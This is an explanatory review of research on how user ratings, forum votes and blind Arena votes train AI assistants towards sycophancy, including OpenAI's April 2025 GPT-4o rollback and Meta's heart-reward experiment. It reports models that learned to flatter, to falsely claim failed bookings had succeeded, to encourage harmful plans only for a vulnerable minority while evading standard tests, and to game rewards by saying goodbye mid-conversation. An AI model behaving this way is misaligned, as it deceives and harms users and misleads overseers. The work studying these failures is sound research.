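In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable assistant with one that presented several perspectives and took no side. Both had the same instructions about tone, and a second processing step removed any validation left in the neutral assistant's replies.

In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either an agreeable assistant or a less agreeable one. Those who used the agreeable assistant rated it higher for understanding and care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (by 0.73). Both groups gave similar ratings for practical advice and new perspectives. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these qualities a user liked.

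Another 500 people tried both assistants and a third that challenged their views, all without labels, and then chose which one to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. They were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

Someone who picks an assistant from three would presumably also prefer it to either of the others alone, so the agreeable assistant should be chosen in at least 54.6% of head-to-head choices. In the earlier worked example, a preference of about that size raised an assistant's rate of agreement with false beliefs from 40% to 64%. The comparison is rough because these people were choosing an assistant rather than a single answer, and many of their beliefs may have been true.

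Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the preference lasts, which affects the outcome of repeated retraining. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used an assistant had up to 12 conversations with the same version. The agreeable version consistently got higher helpfulness ratings than the neutral one. Most measures stayed flat or declined slightly, but people felt increasingly understood, and this feeling grew faster with the agreeable version.

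These results count against the idea that users quickly tire of agreement. But three weeks is a short time, and the assistants had no memory of earlier conversations. People might react differently to an assistant that had spent a year praising every plan they shared with it.

Comparing the agreeable assistant with a neutral one weakens the evidence of harm more than the evidence that people prefer agreeable answers. In another test, with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the agreeable assistant didn't blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore be because disapproval made people more willing to apologise. But the two teams measured different outcomes, and Ibrahim and colleagues did find that, over three weeks, people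 with the agreeable assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

### When more agreement stops raising ratings

Ordinary assistants already agree with users a good deal, so it matters whether more agreement would raise their ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one that put accuracy first, one that was mildly sycophantic, and one that was extremely sycophantic. Each of the 200 participants used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics.

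On a five-point scale, people gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also rated it lower for respect and trust. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed the model towards wrong answers:

| Version | Correct at the end |
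|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% |
| Ordinary | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% |
| Extremely sycophantic | 9% |

Users may therefore give lower ratings to an assistant that agrees less than usual, but not much higher ratings to one that agrees more. If so, training on ratings would discourage a company from making its assistant more accurate under pressure, but wouldn't keep pushing the assistant towards the extreme version. This is uncertain because each version had only about 50 participants. The reported margins of error for comparisons with the accuracy-first version are mostly between a quarter and a third of a point, so the experiment could easily have missed a small preference for extra sycophancy, which reward learning can amplify.

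The accuracy-first version also had instructions to correct users directly, skip needless praise and keep its answers short, so Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked its disagreement or its manner. The difference matters for companies because they can make corrections more gracious without making them less frequent.

Obvious flattery can lower an assistant's ratings. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, ran an experiment with 224 people that varied whether an assistant paid compliments and whether it moved towards the user's opinion. When it did both, people found it less authentic and trusted it less. Both ratings rose when it moved towards the user's opinion but kept a neutral tone.

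People also lose trust when they can see that an agreeable answer is wrong. In a 100-person experiment described in *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), one group received false answers that matched the beliefs the model attributed to them. This group trusted the model only 58% of the time and reported less trust at the end than at the start. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, some users found ChatGPT's constant validation annoying and stopped trusting its feedback, while others valued the support.

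These results suggest that ratings discourage flattery that people recognise. Training on such ratings might remove gushing compliments but preserve quiet agreement, which is harder to notice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called the sycophantic assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest".

### Earlier evidence from annotators

Researchers had found a similar problem in annotators' comparisons before companies were known to train on users' thumbs and heart ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people had preferred it, although they also tended to prefer truthful answers.

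In a separate test, crowdworkers saw a false belief and two replies, one correcting it and one arguing persuasively for it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the falsehood was harder to spot. They hadn't written the prompts and didn't necessarily hold the beliefs, so some of them may simply have been fooled. Private ratings can therefore reward sycophancy even if the raters want the truth.

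The preference for validation also seems to depend on the stakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that from low-stakes to high-stakes prompts, the gap in favour of validating answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters were asking their own questions, so people may want agreement most about their own serious problems, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

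### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

People's ratings show what a reward might favour, but not what an assistant would learn from it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, training made answers like those with a thumbs-up more likely and answers like those with a thumbs-down less likely. The new version then talked to users in the next round.

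They used four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking requests, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did enjoyed it at first and rated the assistant more highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
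- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users, even when their views were extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded these answers. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only a small share did. Even at 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect this behaviour, because the model behaved normally with most users.

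An invented example shows why outvoting the 2% doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that these users give a thumbs-up to 60% of encouraging answers and 20% of honest ones, while everyone else gives one to 5% of encouraging answers and 30% of honest ones. The assistant could follow any of three policies:

| Policy | Overall share of answers with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.1% |
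| Be honest with everyone | 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 30% = 29.8% |
| Encourage only the 2% | 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 30% = 30.6% |

An assistant that has to treat all users alike gets much more approval by being honest. But if it can tell users apart, it gets slightly more approval by encouraging the vulnerable ones. Using paid annotators usually provides some protection against this, because a model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, whereas a user's messages may reveal a great deal about the user.

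Adding safety data to training, or using another model to filter out harmful conversations, helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment's main weakness is that simulated users gave all the ratings. The researchers used prompts to tell these users what to like, so the results can't show how often real users reward such answers. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of users to do so. They add that repeating the experiment with real users would be expensive and possibly unethical, and they cite work by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead human annotators on less sensitive tasks.

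This reply makes the danger plausible, but it doesn't show that 2% would be enough in a real product. At the rate Han and colleagues found for Meta's assistant, a million messages would produce about 1,000 hearts, and perhaps 20 of those would come from a group that made up 2% of users. A large company could collect many more hearts, but its model would still have to recognise the group from noisier clues than the simulated users provided.

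### What later work adds

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or make value judgements or personal decisions for them. In some, Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution or wrote a user's messages to a romantic partner.

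For all three kinds of risk, the flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, and often regretted it. But it remained above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. Ratings can therefore reflect regret only if users discover the problem before they rate the conversation.

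These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. Still, they make it more plausible that some real users reward the behaviour that Williams and colleagues simulated.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit this kind of behaviour. Selecting answers this way had little effect on the behaviour. A reward model built from several kinds of data may therefore be less biased than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but still not correct the behaviour.

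Other recent work suggests that rewarding supportive answers can have fairly modest effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on grades from a language-model judge. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points more common when the grading instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they de-emphasised them. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The extreme behaviour in the simulated-thumbs experiment may therefore depend on how strongly its users rewarded harm.

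Private ratings alone can thus reward sycophancy, but none of these studies measured how much visible votes would add. To find out, researchers could show people either an agreeable answer or a correction, with other users' votes either visible or hidden, and calculate:

effect of visible votes = (agreeable − correction, votes visible) − (agreeable − correction, votes hidden)

Each term is an average rating. The experiments with people estimate only the second bracket. A positive result would mean visible votes widened the gap in favour of agreement, and a negative result would mean they narrowed it. The researchers would also have to let people skip the rating to detect changes in turnout.

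## Preference data taken from places where votes are visible

People on forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange usually vote with the current score in view, so their votes are like those in the half of that experiment where votes were visible. Researchers have turned millions of these votes into training data for reward models, which learn from any herding among the voters as well as their judgement.

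### From forum votes to preference pairs

Annotators are expensive and forum votes are free. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, therefore added a stage to the training of reward models at Anthropic. They trained each model on millions of pairs from public websites before training it on a much smaller set of comparisons for the task they cared about. For Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they scored each answer as follows:

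score = log₂(1 + up-votes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote count scored −1. For each question, the researchers drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better, which gave them 5.8 million training pairs. Because scores were rounded, an answer with 12 up-votes ties with one that has 20, so many answers with small differences in votes were never paired, although an answer with 11 up-votes still outscores one with 10. Acceptance by the asker raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its votes.

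Reddit added 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment. The thread whose last comment had more up-votes was labelled as better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia and involved no votes. In those, an editor had reversed suspected vandalism, and the restored text counted as better than the vandalised version.

The extra stage helped larger models learn more from a few hundred or thousand comparisons. It worked better when the researchers labelled each answer as good or bad than when they trained on the forum's rankings. With 500 comparisons in the final stage, the difference was about five percentage points of accuracy. The researchers suspect that a model has to unlearn a forum's ranking before it can learn a different one. If so, later training could also overwrite some of the effects of herding.

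A pair also records which answer won but not by how much, so a 300 to 20 win gets the same label as a 30 to 20 win. Copying that only inflates the leader's total, as the download counts did for popular songs in the Music Lab, therefore doesn't change the label, but copying that puts the worse answer ahead makes the label wrong. Van de Rijt's results suggest that such reversals tend to correct themselves if enough people keep voting, but in many discussions the voting may stop before that happens.

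A worse answer can also get ahead because it was posted earlier and more people have had time to see it. Askell and colleagues describe no adjustment for this.

### Correcting for a head start

Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) had already tried to make such an adjustment. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, they found that replies posted early in a Reddit discussion attracted more votes and replies. They also cited the Music Lab as a reason not to treat popularity as quality. They therefore compared only replies to the same comment, posted no more than an hour apart, and required a minimum gap between the two scores. They used 133 million pairs to train DialogRPT, a set of models that rank possible replies in a conversation.

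An hour's head start may still be enough to skew the votes. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, a planted up-vote on a Reddit comment had less effect when it came an hour late, which suggests that the first hour matters most. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that social influence and unequal visibility may remain after their filter. As a check, they asked people to compare 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, with five judges per pair and no votes shown.

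The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), by Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, uses a stricter rule. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and law. To build it, the researchers did the following:

1. They took two comments that replied directly to the same post.
2. They found the one with the higher score, meaning up-votes minus down-votes, plus one.
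3. If that comment was the later of the two, they recorded it as preferred.
4. If it was the earlier one, they discarded the pair, because its lead might have come from being visible for longer.

An invented example shows what this does. Comment A is posted first and 1,000 people see it, while 900 people see comment B, which is posted a little later. An ordinary comment is up-voted by 5% of the people who see it, a good comment is up-voted by 7%, and nobody votes down. In the last row, B's first reader happens to up-vote it, and the visible vote makes later readers 25% more likely to do the same. Muchnik and colleagues found an effect of about this size on final ratings.

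| Situation | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result under the timing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comments are ordinary | 50 | 45 | Pair discarded, which avoids a false win for A |
| B is good, A is ordinary | 50 | 63 | B preferred, correctly |
| A is good, B is ordinary | 70 | 45 | Pair discarded, although A deserved to win |
| Both are ordinary, but readers copy B's early vote | 50 | 56 | B preferred, wrongly |

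The rule removes the advantage a comment gets from being visible for longer, but it also discards many correct pairs. It doesn't remove copying, because a later comment can also get a lucky first vote that other voters copy.

It doesn't remove every difference in exposure either, since a lucky vote may move B up the page and give it more readers than A has. If 1,200 people saw B and each judged it independently, B would get 60 votes to A's 50, and the researchers would record B as preferred.

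Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that developers may get better results by using only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score. In the example, this would remove B's false wins, but also its deserved one. A big lead isn't proof of quality, because the planted votes in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment also made very high scores more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite that experiment and warn that a model trained on SHP may not predict what people would prefer if they voted without seeing the score. They also warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

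### Whether forum votes favour agreement

Copying makes these labels less reliable, but it pushes a reward model towards sycophancy only if agreeable comments are more likely to get the early votes. They may not be, because most people who vote on a forum answer didn't ask the question and so have less to gain from flattery than someone rating advice about their own life. Also, about 11% of SHP's pairs come from Change My View, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

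Gao and colleagues used DialogRPT to score several replies to someone who says they love natural language processing. "Me too!" scored lowest for expected votes, and a reply recommending a free textbook scored highest. This is a single example, and "Me too!" is dull as well as agreeable, but it also suggests that bare agreement gets few votes on Reddit.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward answers that match their own beliefs. If they do, the effect should appear in the extra point that Askell and colleagues gave to answers the asker accepted, because the asker is the person most likely to want agreement. The Stack Exchange data therefore combines the asker's judgement with votes that may involve herding.

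### Current use

At least one large company still uses forum votes in training. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. The team first trained a separate model on 800,000 preference pairs from each of three sites and tested how well each model predicted other preferences. One test used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers without seeing anyone else's vote. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored 62.8% on this test, the one trained on Quora 60.2% and the one trained on Reddit 55.1%. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored 60.2%, and guessing would give about 50%.

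Visible votes on Stack Exchange therefore contain information about what people choose when they can't see votes. Heavier herding might explain Reddit's weaker result, but the sites also differ in their subjects, users and the kinds of answers they attract.

Wang and colleagues then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They paired answers with different net votes and took account of the size of the gap. With more data, the models became steadily better at detecting factual errors planted in answers and at rejecting well-written answers that missed the point. They showed no such trend in predicting subjective preferences. After training the models further on human comparisons, the team used them in its own reinforcement learning and reports gains of 4% to 8% on its in-house tests.

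More votes made the models better at finding errors, which probably would not have happened if herding had overwhelmed the voters' judgement. Early luck tends to average out over millions of pairs, though a shared taste for a certain style would not. Detecting a planted error is different from refusing to agree with a mistaken user, so these results don't show whether the reward favours sycophancy.

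It is harder to tell who uses the Stanford data. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, which has more than a million rows, adds Stack Exchange data to the Reddit data. Anyone can download SHP-2 and its predecessor, but that doesn't show that any company trains a current assistant on them.

All of these pairs compare answers written by people. The closest equivalent for an assistant's own answers is the likes on Grok's public replies, though it is unclear whether they are used as reward. A shared channel or group chat could raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since one colleague's thumbs-up may influence the next. But the reactions colleagues see may never enter the training data, and the feedback that does may come from a separate, private button.

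### Blind votes on Arena

Arena is a public site for comparing models. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was previously called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The answers are new, so there are no earlier votes to copy. This rules out the kind of herding measured in the experiments with planted votes, though a visitor who recognises a model's style could still be swayed by its reputation.

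The site uses a version of the Bradley–Terry formula to combine the votes into a score for each model. On this kind of scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of comparisons between them.

These votes can also serve as training data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a small reward model trained on 155,577 of them and tested on comparisons in science, mathematics and programming that qualified people or automatic checks had judged. The model's error was 0.663, on a scale where always answering "50–50" gives 0.693. That is equivalent to giving the better answer a 52% chance every time. The equivalent figure rose to 57% when the researchers gave more weight to the votes that helped most with technical questions. So even votes cast independently can be a poor guide to technical quality.

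Blind voting also leaves untouched the preference for validation that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among the site's voters.

### Unequal exposure on Arena

Even when earlier votes are hidden, people may be shown some models much more often than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data covering two million comparisons and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, which they disclose. They found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data.

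LMArena deliberately showed some models more often than others. Its leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025) gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after its release. Models in the overall top ten had a weight of 3, so after the initial period a model in tenth place would appear about three times as often as one in eleventh. The organisers wanted visitors to see good answers, but the effect resembles that of the Music Lab's ranked menu, where a high position brought a song more listeners.

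Unlike a song's download count, an Arena score does not rise just because a model appears more often. The site also reweights its data to correct for unequal sampling. Extra appearances mainly help a company by giving it more data, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to that model.

To test how useful such data could be, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising Arena's share of the examples from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that the same model would have gained as much with human voters.

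That objection is fair, but the experiment still makes a feedback loop plausible. A highly ranked model appears more often, which gives its company more data it can use to fit its next model to the site's visitors. This would be cumulative advantage without herding. Nobody in the dispute has shown the whole loop operating on the live site.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about how much exposure open models get. Arena complained that the researchers had put the share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. They attribute another 29.7% to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers may keep the training data or code private. The two groups together make up 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

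Arena has since changed how it describes its sampling. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) describes sampling as "typically uniform" but lists new and leading models as possible exceptions. A more recent version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions those models but still allows adjustments for the sake of visitors' experience.

### Private testing

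A company could also test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. This can raise the published score even if the versions are identical, because every score contains some random error and the company picks the highest. If the typical error is 10 points, the best of ten identical versions will score on average about 15 points above its true strength, and the best of 27 about 20 points above.

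To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. That was correct, but a company benefits from such noise when it can choose which score to publish.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Using simulations, Singh and colleagues estimated a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. It also said that any provider could test several versions, and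 that new votes soon remove the effect of luck. Arena now marks the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that reflects a taste voters share. If the versions really differ, picking the winner selects whatever the site's visitors like, much as best-of-N selects whatever a reward model scores highly. In April 2025, after questions about Meta's Llama 4 entry, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If visitors prefer to have their views confirmed, a company that tests 27 versions is more likely to find one that confirms them, and new blind votes will support its choice.

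## What happened when assistants were trained on private reaction buttons

OpenAI and Meta have both described what happened when they trained assistants on private reactions, which users gave without seeing anyone else's. OpenAI described the sycophantic April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and Meta described its experiment with hearts.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

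In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from that week, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post on May 2, the company states that the update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also states that the new model, besides flattering people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

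OpenAI is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen cases in which memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

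*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a blunter account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that teams at OpenAI traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Neither of OpenAI's posts includes an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs ratings.

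A new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one stays the same. Suppose that a company's main reward scores corrections 0.2 higher than agreement with a false belief, while predicted thumbs-up scores agreement 0.5 higher. If the main reward has weight w and the thumbs have the rest, the total gap in favour of agreement is:

gap = w × (−0.2) + (1 − w) × 0.5

With the main reward alone, the gap is −0.2. With weights of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on the thumbs, it is +0.01. In the earlier model of training, with β at 5 and a starting rate of 40%, agreement would fall to about 20% with the main reward alone and rise to about 41% with the two combined. The main reward would still have more than twice the weight of the thumbs, but training would no longer reduce sycophancy. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

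### A live test with the same bias

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different people and compares the results. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The results were favourable.

Thumbs ratings had therefore helped both to train the update and to evaluate it. Suppose, as in the earlier retraining example, that users give a thumbs-up to 6% of agreeable answers and 5% of blunter ones. A model that is agreeable 20% of the time would get a thumbs-up on 5.2% of its answers, and one that is agreeable 41% of the time would get one on 5.41%. The A/B test would show 4% more thumbs-ups because the model had become more agreeable. Such a test can show that a reward model's predictions of what users like are wrong, but it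 can't detect when users prefer worse answers.

The other measures came from the same users and gave the same result. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Users in the live test preferred the answers of the winning version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. As with private testing on Arena, picking the most popular version selected for approval, and here training had already selected for approval too.

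The return rates also complicate a remedy OpenAI promised in its first post, which was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. HH did well on daily returns too, even though a company might hope that people who enjoy flattery in the moment would use a flattering product less over time. A useful long-term measure would have to cover a longer period or track something other than use.

The main warning came from the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. By the company's account, some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before launch measured it, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy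 test in 2022.

OpenAI launched the update because users in the live test had liked it, and later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

### The public reaction

Once everyone had the update, OpenAI's most vocal users complained almost immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

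One possible reason a version could win a live test and then cause an outcry is that average approval can rise even if a minority strongly objects, since a thumbs-down counts the same whether someone is mildly annoyed or alarmed. Another is that public complaints let people compare answers. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT has called brilliant may think less of the compliment after seeing that ChatGPT also encouraged the cereal cafe. People rating privately can't make that comparison, because each sees only their own conversation.

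People could also copy one another's opinions in public, which they couldn't do when pressing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some of the complaints may therefore have been herding, and if so, herding helped to remove the flattery.

The correction was incomplete. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

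### Meta's experiment with hearts

The Meta study provides measurements that OpenAI's posts lack. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predicted continued use of the assistant better than thumbs-up did. If the share of answers a person hearted on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

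The researchers trained their classifier on a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. Only 0.1% of real messages had one, so the researchers oversampled them to give the classifier enough positive examples. On new data, the classifier scored an answer with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave those versions.

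They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
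| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. If we apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the average scores, people would prefer the original version's answer to the middle version's about 52% of the time, and to the most heavily trained version's about 56% of the time.

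The 28% rise in hearts is well beyond chance, but the smaller rise is less certain. Its margin of error runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats prompts as independent, but one person can send many prompts and give several hearts, so the true margin is probably wider and could include zero.

### What the assistant learned

The rise in "bye" is a case of *reward gaming*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Users often gave a heart as they finished a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The classifier could not distinguish hearts given for the goodbye itself from hearts given because the conversation was ending. Training then produced more goodbyes, including some in the middle of conversations. When one user typed gibberish several times, the most heavily trained version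 repeatedly said goodbye.

Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% rise in hearts. Even if the word "bye" doubled an answer's chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of messages would raise the total by only about 2%. The answers also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be a real improvement.

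None of this measures sycophancy directly. An assistant can say a cheerful goodbye without endorsing a false belief, and it can correct someone warmly. To measure sycophancy, the researchers would have had to give all three versions the same prompts from mistaken users and count how often each agreed.

Some of their findings are concerning. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone or style. A reward based on it would do little to stop an assistant from agreeing with a mistaken user, though it might not encourage agreement either. The classifier also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and removing such cases from its training data helped only slightly. Refusing a request and correcting a belief both disappoint people, so training on hearts may also discourage corrections, but the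 study didn't test this.

Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's chat characters, found a similar pattern with thumbs-up. People tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The researchers say this reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. That seems too strong, since these phrases are ordinary politeness, but a reward model could still learn to score pleasantries above substance.

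### Whose taste the ratings represent

Users of Meta's assistant gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, probably because they had to hold a finger on the message and then choose the symbol. The figure is a share of messages, not of users, so 1,000 hearts could come from 1,000 users or from 100 who gave ten each.

Hearts were also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, including recommendations, personal writing and those where people bonded with the assistant. If 10% of a million messages belonged to emotional conversations, and 0.5% of those got a heart compared with 0.055% of the rest, the emotional conversations would supply 500 hearts and all the others 495. About half of the reward model's examples of approval would then come from a tenth of the messages. The model might learn to favor warm answers even to tax questions, because its training data would include few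 hearts from such questions to teach it a different preference.

Adding hearts to bring their share of the training data to 10% doesn't solve this, because the extra examples come from the same sort of people in the same sort of conversation. A large number of users doesn't solve it either, because it would only give a more precise measure of the taste of people who give hearts.

The timing of a reaction also matters. Nie and colleagues noticed that people rarely gave a thumbs-up when an assistant asked a clarifying question, but often gave one when it later provided a concrete answer. A reward model trained on those ratings favoured long answers over questions, even though the question may have made the later answer possible. The model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the person had seemed earlier in the conversation.

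Using single reactions instead of comparisons seems to be a smaller problem. Han and colleagues took pairs of answers that annotators had compared and kept one answer from each pair at random, labelled as the winner or loser. A reward model trained on these was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. But every answer in this test had a label, unlike in a product, where people choose whether to react.

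The people who give feedback may also change over time. Sharma and colleagues examined rated Claude conversations and found that those that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was because of changes in Claude, in users' trust in AI, or in who gave ratings. A company that trains on each month's ratings can similarly mistake a change in who presses the button for a change in what all users want.

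### Company practice since the rollback

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and used the score as part of the reward when training GPT-5, released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test prompts, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests of the fast model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

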